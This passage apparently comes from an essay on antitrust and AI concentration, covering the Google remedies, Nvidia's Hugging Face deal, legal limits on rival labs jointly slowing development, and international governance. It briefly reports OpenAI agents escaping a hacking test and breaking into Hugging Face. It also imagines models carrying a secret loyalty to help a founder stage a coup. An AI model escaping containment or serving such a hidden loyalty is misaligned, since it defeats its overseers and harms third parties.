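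Mehta wrote that generative AI, which produces text or images, "changed the course of this case". No witness at the 2023 trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing made it a central issue. Mehta therefore tried to stop Google from extending its dominance into AI. The ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's Gemini app, and AI companies can apply for the shared data.

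Competition from AI may also have made Mehta more lenient. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) concluded that this competition spared Google the worst outcomes. But Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser mainly because Google had not used it to carry out the illegal restraints. He let Google keep paying to be the default search engine because a ban would hurt the companies that receive the money, some of them severely. He said he might reconsider a ban if competition failed to recover, as Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* reported.

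Antitrust specialists disagreed about the result. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thought Mehta was right not to order a break-up and had mostly fitted the remedy to the offence. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argued that Google was exceptionally well placed to turn its monopoly in search into dominance in generative AI. It also noted that the Justice Department had at first wanted Google to give up its interests in rival AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic.

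The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but according to MacRumors, Google still did not have to hand over any data in late May because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for which companies qualify. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reported that in November the committee of experts overseeing the remedies told Mehta that Google could feasibly share its search results with AI companies while preventing "grounding", the use of search results to support a chatbot's answers.

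Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling, or at least to keep its data from companies such as OpenAI, since their products did not exist in the period the case covers. The government wants the court to uphold the ruling but stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Dreid (2026) reported in October, in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, that the states have asked the court to ban Google from paying for default status. The court will hear arguments in January 2027, and its decision could take months more.

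Courts have broken up dominant companies before. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting Standard Oil into 34 companies. In 1982 the telephone company AT&T agreed to give up its local networks to settle a government case, and two years later they became seven regional companies. Judges have been more reluctant since. An appeals court overturned an order to split Microsoft in 2001, and a judge in Virginia recently refused to break up Google's business of placing online ads, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

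Dividing an AI developer would also be harder than dividing Standard Oil, whose refineries already stood in different states. A court could give each of two successor companies a copy of the same model. They would compete from the first day, but their models would start with the same faults, and the companies would have to divide the researchers and data centres.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where 18 million developers find and share AI models. The site hosts more than three million open-weight models. The price is $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion for employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

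The purchase would not change the HHI for AI chips, because Hugging Face doesn't make any. The concern is vertical, because developers who want to run an open-weight model often start at Hugging Face, and other chipmakers use the site to test and tune their hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models from the site run best on its own chips.

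The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden. Officials have also explored whether Nvidia allocated more of its scarce AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* The investigation may not lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

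In Europe it is less clear who can review the deal. A merger normally goes to the Commission only if at least two of the companies each have annual sales in the EU of more than €250 million, or €100 million under an alternative test for deals that affect several countries. Hugging Face lets most people use its site for free, so its European sales are probably below both figures. Even €250 million is only about 2 per cent of what Nvidia is paying. Sales are a poor measure of Hugging Face's value, which lies in its position between developers and everyone who wants to reach them.

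The Commission can still review some deals that fall below the thresholds if a national regulator refers them. Germany and Austria can review some deals because of their price and then refer them to the Commission. Other countries can call in small deals that seem to threaten competition. Italy did this in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently. The Commission accepted the case and approved the purchase without conditions, but Nvidia still asked the EU's General Court to rule that the Commission should never have taken the case. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review purchases of small companies with important technology, though Germany and Austria should still be able to refer deals.

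By December 2025, authorities in the United States, Britain, the EU, France, South Korea and China had all looked into Nvidia's business, but Kirkwood (2025) judged in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that these efforts had largely stalled. Kirkwood thought governments' own plans to build AI infrastructure put the investigations at further risk, since a government that wants a hundred thousand Nvidia chips may hesitate to sue the company that allocates them.

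### Where the law runs out

The forum commenter worried mainly about speed. The table's last column shows how far the cost of matching a given AI model would fall during each case if that cost kept halving every eight months.

| Case | Start | Outcome | Duration | Fall in cost at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Lawsuit, November 1906 | Break-up confirmed, May 1911 | 4½ years | about 110-fold |
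| AT&T | Lawsuit, November 1974 | Break-up, January 1984 | 9 years | about 13,000-fold |
| Google search | Lawsuit, October 2020 | Final judgment, December 2025 | 5 years | about 200-fold |
| Meta and WhatsApp | Investigation, December 2025 | Interim order, June 2026 | 6 months | about 1.7-fold |

The Meta case shows that a regulator can act in time when it only has to restore what existed a few months earlier. That wouldn't have worked against Google, whose exclusive contracts had been in place for more than a decade. An interim order also requires an obvious change to reverse, and there is none when a company just improves faster than its rivals.

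It is even harder for competition law to stop a company from growing on its own. Merger control applies when one company buys another, but OpenAI built ChatGPT itself and needed no approval to add users, however many it had. No law requires a company to seek approval before it trains a better model or reinvests its profits in another data centre. Companies can also get much of what they want from a rival without buying it, as Nvidia did in 2025 when it licensed the technology of the chip company Groq and hired its engineers, though officials have looked at that deal too.

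Antitrust law also looks for harm to a market. Senator John Sherman, who gave the 1890 law its name, compared monopolists to kings and worried about their power as well as their prices, but modern courts look mainly at prices, output, quality and innovation. Suppose a company has only 20 per cent of the market for AI, but one country's army and police use its models, and it has built into them a secret loyalty that could help its founder stage a coup. If competition is healthy and customers pay a fair price, an antitrust lawyer would have no case. Other laws forbid coups, but enforcing them would depend on some of the institutions that use the AI.

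Conversely, economic power can turn into political power and weaken enforcement. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that market power gives a company the means and motive to seek political influence, which it can then use to protect its market power. This could be a concern with Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, often appears with President Trump. Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia shares, though NDTV reports no sign that he is involved in the investigation. A Justice Department spokesperson declined to discuss the case but said the department would "prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence".

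Finally, many of the most important suppliers are foreign companies or controlled by foreign states. Competition law can still reach foreign private companies to some extent. The Commission gave orders to Meta, which is American, and US courts could in principle punish ASML for conduct that harmed American customers. But no American judge could split up TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and there is no world competition authority to do so. Akimitsu argues that foreign ownership and control put the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain beyond the reach of antitrust, so governments use export controls and industrial policy instead. For private companies, that claim is too strong.

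Akimitsu's argument is more convincing when the foreign supplier acts on its government's orders. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, and a jury eventually found against the makers. China's government said it had required the companies to coordinate, and in 2021 an appeals court dismissed the case out of respect for Chinese law. A government that ordered its gallium producers to restrict exports could give them the same defence. The forum commenter raised the related possibility that a company might build up its power in a poor country whose officials it could corrupt. Shah first answered that AI researchers wouldn't want to move there, but he conceded that automated mines and factories would need only a few human figureheads.

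### The case for waiting

Many people think that regulators should do less about AI. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that AI has already revived competition with Google, and that no company is now likely to compete in the conventional way, by catching up with it in search. If so, Mehta's data-sharing order may help competitors with a strategy they have already abandoned. Google similarly says in its appeal that AI companies have succeeded "as wildly as any technology in human history" without help from a court.

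The government's case against IBM, then the dominant computer maker, supports this view. The Justice Department sued in January 1969 and dropped the case 13 years later, calling it without merit. By then smaller computers were already eroding the market the department had tried to open to competition, and the PC would soon erode it much faster. Generalizing from this kind of experience, the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued in 1984 that a monopoly a court wrongly tolerates tends to weaken by itself, because high prices attract new competitors, but a court that wrongly condemns a useful practice may forbid it to everyone for decades.

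Intervention has other drawbacks. If Google had to stop paying for default status, Mozilla would lose much of the income that supports its Firefox browser, one of the few alternatives to Chrome. Besanson favours regulation but thinks that requiring perfectly equal treatment of rivals would go too far, because companies would invest less in computing if they could never favour their own products. Judge Mehta wrote that the Google case required him to predict the future, which he did not consider a judge's strength.

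This is currently the better argument about the market in AI models. Three American companies were nearly level in October, an open-weight model was about three months behind, and no regulator could have predicted in 2023 which companies would lead. The argument is weaker for AI chips, where customers have complained about one supplier for years. Easterbrook's reasoning also assumes that a monopolist's rivals can still enter the market later. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent them from entering, and nobody could then correct the mistake of tolerating it.

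That favours modest steps that keep rivals in the market while their chances are still good, but it doesn't justify breaking up every leader. An order to restore access to WhatsApp is easy to reverse if it proves wrong, whereas undoing a merger is slow and expensive. Regulators therefore have more reason to examine Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face closely before it is completed than to punish a laboratory for having the best model.

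### Eighteen days in June

Three days after the Commission's order to Meta, the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which withdrew its two newest models. Officials did not have to define a market, prove that Anthropic had power in it or wait for a trial. They lifted the controls 18 days later. Six years of litigation had not yet made Google share any data.

The forum commenter therefore seems to have been right to worry about antitrust but wrong to expect every part of government to be slow. Officials can act quickly against an American AI company when they believe national security is at stake and the company is willing to obey. They would probably act even faster against a company that seemed about to become more powerful than they were.

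But export controls are a poor replacement for competition law. Withdrawing two models left customers with fewer to choose from and gave Anthropic's competitors an advantage they had not earned. Google could question witnesses, present its own evidence and appeal before it had to share anything, whereas Anthropic would have had to challenge its order after losing the models. Officials could also use this power to help a favored company, by withdrawing its rivals' products. The power is useful against a dominant company only as long as the government can be trusted with it. A government that could switch off any frontier model at will, and keep the best ones for its own use, might have more control over AI than any company it restrained.

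## Whether rival AI companies may agree to slow down

Competition law makes rival companies decide separately what to sell and when. This can keep them racing, because a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. As Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI wrote into its safety rules in 2025 that it might relax them if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. If every company would rather wait but none will wait alone, the natural solution is an agreement to wait together, which in most industries would be a cartel.

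### What competitors may agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would outlaw a bakery's promise to sell all its bread to one café, so American courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal per se, which means that a plaintiff normally has to prove only that the competitors agreed, and the court won't consider evidence that the agreement did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The Justice Department can prosecute cartels as crimes, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

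Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. If four companies each decide to wait because they can see the others waiting, they are acting within the law, even though their customers wait just as long as they would under an agreement.

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Unlike the American per se rule, it lets companies defend even a serious restriction. They must show that the agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, and that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must also be indispensable to achieving that benefit, and it must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

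US antitrust law allows competitors to lobby the government together. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of railways had not broken the law by campaigning for legislation that would hurt trucking companies, even if they wanted to destroy the truckers' business. But this protection does not cover competitors who jointly restrict their own services to pressure the government. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had together refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. AI companies are therefore allowed to ask Congress to slow them all down, but they are not allowed to stop work together until Congress agrees.

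### Incident reports and safety tests

Suppose one company's AI agents break out of a test environment through a badly configured server, and the company tells three rivals how it happened and how to fix the flaw. An American court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm to competition, since all four companies still compete for the same customers. Felstead (2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*) thinks most such exchanges would survive a legal challenge, but that uncertainty about the law may deter companies from trying them. US officials said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about hacking threats, and Congress added an explicit antitrust exemption for this in 2015.

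A report that an AI company shares with its rivals becomes legally risky if it adds that the company will postpone its next model until March. The rivals then know they can slow down until then, and European regulators may treat an exchange of future plans as a "restriction by object", which is illegal without proof that it harmed competition. The companies could avoid this by sending reports through an intermediary that removes dates and prices. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an information-sharing arrangement in 2025, though it has published few details.

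The four companies could also write a common test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Each company would run the test, publish its score and decide for itself what to do. This would probably be lawful too. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and an American law on joint research requires courts to judge many such projects under the rule of reason rather than automatically treat them as illegal. If the companies notify the government, the law can also limit any damages to their customers' actual losses.

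A common test can still harm competition if the companies design it to exclude a competitor. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical pipe packed a meeting of a private standards body to keep plastic pipe out of its safety code. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust exemption for lobbying did not protect them, even though many local governments routinely adopted the code as law. An AI test that required developers to be able to recall every copy of a model would similarly exclude all open-weight models, however safe they were otherwise.

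Companies could also treat a common standard as a ceiling. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI companies would risk similar fines if they agreed not to advertise better scores than the test required.

### A joint delay of 90 days

The hardest case is an agreement to hold every new model for 90 days so that outsiders can test it. Customers would have to use older models for three months, which looks like a limit on output. Felstead sees a considerable risk that an American court would condemn such an agreement outright. If 100 million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month (an invented figure), they would lose $600 million over the three months, and the companies would owe three times that in damages, or $1.8 billion.

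The companies could argue for the rule of reason on the ground that judges have no experience with such agreements. But even under that rule, they could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. A society of engineers tried this in the 1970s, defending its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering would make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected the defence in 1978 because Congress had already chosen competition. The AI companies would do better to argue that testing makes their models better products. A judge might then ask why each company couldn't test its own models and advertise that it had done so.

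Felstead compares four ways of arranging a pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had set out in 2023.

| How the pause comes about | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a test | High risk of outright condemnation |
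| Each company signs separately with the same auditor, and all pause when the auditor fails one model | Risky, but an independent auditor and objective tests help the case for the rule of reason |
| A law or regulation requires the pause | Lawful |

Rival AI companies may not reduce their antitrust risk much by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor instead of agreeing with each other to slow down. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had used separate e-book contracts with five publishers to organise a price-fixing conspiracy among them.

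The companies would have a better chance in Europe, where agreements that restrict competition can be exempted. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that a plan by Irish beef processors to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter had the object of restricting competition, but it left open whether the plan could be exempted. In 1999 the Commission had exempted washing-machine makers with over 90 per cent of European sales who agreed to stop making their least efficient machines. It counted the benefit to the environment as well as savings on electricity bills. AI companies could likewise point to the hacking or accidents that a delay would prevent. They would still have to show that 90 days was no longer than necessary and that slowing down separately would not work.

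### The calls for a slowdown

Whether rival AI companies may agree to slow down became an urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attempting a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. That month, senior employees of several AI companies also signed a statement asking the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei acknowledged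 that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says those conversations would cover joint limits on the pace of development.

The heads of rival companies responded within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, but soon added that companies didn't have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said companies that wanted to slow down should do so without asking permission, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*.

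Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he called this a personal opinion (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The same week, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had already tried to legislate such an exemption. The EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, which is nearly the opposite of Amodei's view, while a senior American official wanted to hear more before judging any collaboration (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

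### The lawsuit

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through their public statements on 12 September, and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination back to the July statement and do not object to companies slowing down individually (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Nor do they object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, so their case avoids the legal protection for lobbying (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

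Public statements can help prove a conspiracy. In 2016 a federal judge let passengers proceed with a suit against four airlines whose executives had publicly praised "capacity discipline", and two of the airlines later settled for a total of $60 million. The AI plaintiffs could also point to an interview in which Altman, asked why the companies' leaders didn't simply meet and agree, said he thought they would and hinted that private talks had begun.

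But "Dario is right" doesn't specify what Musk would delay or for how long. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Musk nor Altman fully endorsed the plan. Google then released several more Gemini 4 models that autumn, which is hard to reconcile with a working agreement to slow down. On the public evidence, the case that the companies made such an agreement looks weak, though private messages between them could change that.

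### An accord and a refusal

On 29 September six technology executives, including Amodei and Musk, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

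The president's support would not protect the companies if those meetings produced a joint delay. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from oil companies, which said that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices. Only Congress can grant an exemption. Felstead notes that it has already done so in the Defense Production Act, which provides a defence for voluntary agreements that the president approves for national defence.

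Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

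Other officials were more conciliatory but still saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any leading AI company with a concern could have a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the division under President Biden, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

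Kanter's answer is convincing for incident reports and common tests, but not for joint limits on the pace of AI development. The 2014 statement on hacking threats, which Woodward mentioned as a model, doesn't settle whether companies may agree on when to release models or how capable to make them. A company could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue over a plan. Even after a favourable letter, the department could still sue later, and so could customers.

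### Keeping rivals level, or keeping them on top

A joint slowdown could keep one company from getting far ahead of the others. If AI's capability doubled every month, a company that stopped alone for three months to fix a safety problem would fall eightfold behind a rival that had been its equal, but two that stopped together would stay level. As AI takes over more of the research, a company that pauses alone loses more ground, so an agreement becomes more valuable to any company that wants to be careful.

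If AI companies agree to delay only their releases, they can still use their new models to build better ones. Customers would have to wait, and outsiders would know less about which company was ahead. To prevent one company from gaining a large lead, the agreement would have to delay research as well.

Others argue that a slowdown would entrench today's leaders. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls the proposal a way of raising rivals' costs, since Anthropic would accept outside evaluators and then ask governments to impose them on everyone else. It cites the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists supported a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and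 bootleggers supported it because it brought them customers. The newspaper says Anthropic plays both roles, making the moral case for the rules while standing to gain from them.

An agreement among the leaders alone would not entrench them for long, because companies outside it could catch up, just as drillers in Texas benefit when OPEC cuts oil production. The leaders would be much safer if regulation also slowed down the outsiders, which is why Ferguson objected to combining the two. The cost of compliance alone can slow them down. A hypothetical cost of $100 million a year would take 1 per cent of the income of a company that earns $10 billion, but 50 per cent of the income of one that earns $200 million.

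A joint slowdown would also let one committee decide how fast all four companies' models improved, though customers could still choose among them and market concentration as measured by the HHI would not change. The committee would need to know what each company was building, and its members might be tempted to discuss prices too. If it kept the best models from the public while its members used them, a few executives would share the kind of lead that competition among them now prevents.

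These dangers make the industry a poor choice to set the pace by itself, but they don't refute Amodei's warning, since a proposal can be both sincere and profitable. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* raises a similar concern about METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. It notes that METR has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. An auditor that could stop work at four companies would have to be independent of all of them.

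### A limit set by law

By November Amodei was proposing legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a complete pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He called for mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside every leading company, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposal would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work.

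Suppose a company had to wait 90 days before using each new generation of AI for research. If a generation takes 270 days to develop, the wait would extend that to 360, and the company would progress at three-quarters of its former speed. If AIs doing the research cut development time to 10 days, each generation would take 100 days with the wait, and progress would be a tenth as fast. The rule would therefore slow the runaway development that might produce a decisive strategic advantage far more than it would slow ordinary development. But a company could weaken the rule's effect by continuing research with its older model during the wait, or avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable". Amodei's plan gives no numerical thresholds.

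A law requiring AI companies to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring with one another. It would also be easier to enforce than a private agreement. Courts don't enforce illegal cartel agreements, so a company that broke one by releasing its model early would gain customers without facing a court penalty. A law would bind even companies that never wanted to slow down, and officials could fine those that broke it. Those officials would answer to courts and voters, unlike a committee of chief executives.

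Companies could still shape the law to suit themselves. Amodei would apply it only to frontier companies, which protects small newcomers until they come close enough to threaten the leaders. He also opposes using the law to shield companies from lawsuits over harm, and would let states impose stricter rules. Those choices make the plan less favourable to the incumbents than the antitrust exemption they requested. Enforcement is a larger weakness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that companies could technically satisfy the rules with risk reports that reveal little, and says outside evaluators have not received the full access Amodei promised.

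Legislation is also slower than an agreement. Companies could start sharing incident reports this week, and there is little reason to make them wait for Congress. There is more reason to make them wait before jointly delaying products, because that kind of agreement carries most of the legal risk and gives the companies most of the power. Anthropic has done what Sacks suggested and slowed down alone, postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

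An American law would bind SpaceXAI and Meta but not the Chinese company Moonshot, whose best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leaders in December. If the American companies made no progress for 90 days and Moonshot kept its pace, it would almost catch up, though it might also slow down if it had been learning from their new models. Amodei would therefore have the United States keep restricting exports of AI chips to China while it seeks an agreement with the Chinese government.

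## Whether international institutions would check a single system or become one

An AI company can release the same model in a hundred countries on one day, but each competition authority works for a single government or, in the EU's case, a bloc of 27 countries. This gap between global markets and national laws also weakens Amodei's plan for a legal limit on the pace of AI. States have often set up international bodies to close such gaps. Most of these bodies have been too weak to restrain a great power, but some newer proposals would create one strong enough to raise the worry that it would itself become the dominant system.

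### How far a national law reaches

American courts once assumed that antitrust law stopped at the border. An appeals court changed this in 1945, in a case about aluminium producers from Canada and Europe. They had set up a Swiss company that gave each of them a production quota. Judge Learned Hand ruled that foreigners who made such an agreement abroad broke American law if they meant to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. Lawyers call this the effects doctrine. Congress limited it in 1982 to effects that are direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable. The EU's highest court approved a similar test in 2017, in a case about the American chipmaker Intel, which had paid the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to delay laptops that used a competitor's chips.

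In practice, a regulator's power over a foreign company depends on what the company could lose in the regulator's country. The European Commission can threaten Meta with a large fine because Meta sells a lot of advertising in Europe. Other governments may also resist, as Britain did in 1980 when it passed a law that stops its courts from enforcing American awards of triple damages.

The effects doctrine leaves some buyers unprotected, because each country protects its own market. An American law of 1918 lets exporters form cartels as long as they don't harm competition in America. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that foreign companies overcharged abroad by a worldwide vitamin cartel could not sue in America if their losses were independent of the cartel's effects there. Suppose an AI monopolist charged fair prices in America and Europe but exploited its customers in fifty poorer countries.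 Those customers would depend on fifty small authorities, and the company might choose to leave any one of those countries rather than obey its authority.

### Why there is no world competition authority

In March 1948, 53 countries signed the Havana Charter, which would have created an International Trade Organization. One chapter dealt with cartels and monopolies. It would have let a government complain about a company whose conduct harmed trade. The organization would have investigated and recommended a remedy, but only national governments could have acted against the company. The US Congress still would not approve the charter. Protectionists thought it opened American markets too far, and many business groups thought it gave other governments too many exceptions. President Truman gave up seeking approval in December 1950, and other countries had been waiting for the United States to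 approve it first. Only a provisional agreement on tariffs survived, and it had no rules on cartels.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced that agreement in 1995, and the EU soon proposed adding competition to the WTO's work. The proposal was modest, requiring each member to ban the worst cartels and treat foreign companies fairly without creating a world authority. Many developing countries objected to the cost and feared they could no longer favour their own young industries. American officials did not want trade diplomats second-guessing their prosecutors. A meeting in Cancún collapsed in September 2003, partly because of disagreement over this and related subjects, and the next year the members dropped competition from the negotiations.

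Competition officials had meanwhile found a way to cooperate without a treaty. In October 2001, authorities from 14 jurisdictions founded the International Competition Network, which now has about 140 members. It recommends good practices, such as reviewing a merger only if the deal has a real connection with the reviewing country's territory. It also helps authorities examining the same deal coordinate, and they can share a company's confidential documents if the company signs a waiver. But the network cannot give orders, and mainland China's authority has long stayed out of it.

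Many governments at least agree on the aim. A statement on AI from a Paris summit in February 2025 called for avoiding "market concentration", according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists 58 countries, including China, as signatories, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States, home to most of the companies concerned, did not sign. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the United States reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, while Britain, which also refused to sign, wanted more practical detail on global governance.

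### One merger and nine regulators

Even without a world authority, one national regulator can sometimes block a deal worldwide. In October 2016 the American chip company Qualcomm agreed to buy NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars, and later raised its offer to $44 billion. The deal needed approval from nine jurisdictions, and eight gave it, including the United States and the EU. China, which was in a trade dispute with the United States, never did. Qualcomm abandoned the purchase in July 2018 and paid NXP $2 billion in compensation.

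China's competition law set a maximum fine of only 500,000 yuan, then about $75,000, for completing a merger without permission, although officials could also order the companies to separate. But customers in China provided about two-thirds of Qualcomm's revenue, so the company could not risk defying the government there.

A country has less power over a company that does less business there. Suppose a merger would add $2 billion a year to two companies' profits. A country where they make $10 billion a year in profit can stop the deal by threatening to shut them out. If they make only $500 million there, they can merge, leave the country and still be $1.5 billion a year better off. They might also satisfy the regulator by selling their local business, which would protect customers in that country but let the merger go ahead everywhere else.

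China would therefore have little leverage over a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither offers its chatbot in mainland China. The EU would have much more, as it does over Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face if it can establish jurisdiction. But Qualcomm's experience suggests that a regulator may use its veto for reasons that have little to do with competition.

### Advice and common standards

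International bodies for AI could do more than competition authorities, depending on the powers that states gave them. The least demanding power is to advise. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and its 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026. They warned of harm to users' mental health, destructive uses and the difficulty of controlling the technology, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Such a panel can establish facts that rival governments both accept, but it can't make them act. The UN's climate panel, for example, has reported since 1990, and global emissions are much higher now than in that year.

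On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on member states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight (Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). His term ends in 2026, so his successor would have to see the work through. Rivalry between the United States and China also makes agreement difficult.

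A smaller group had already begun to write standards two weeks earlier, on 9 November. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil-society organisations signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026)). They agreed to build a common method for testing advanced models and a public collection of results that are safe to publish. Developers also promised to let qualified outsiders test their models and to have ways of shutting the models down (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026)).

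BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the video conference, but it did not list their countries as signatories. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* points out that the text has no penalties and names no international authority that could order a company to suspend a model. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

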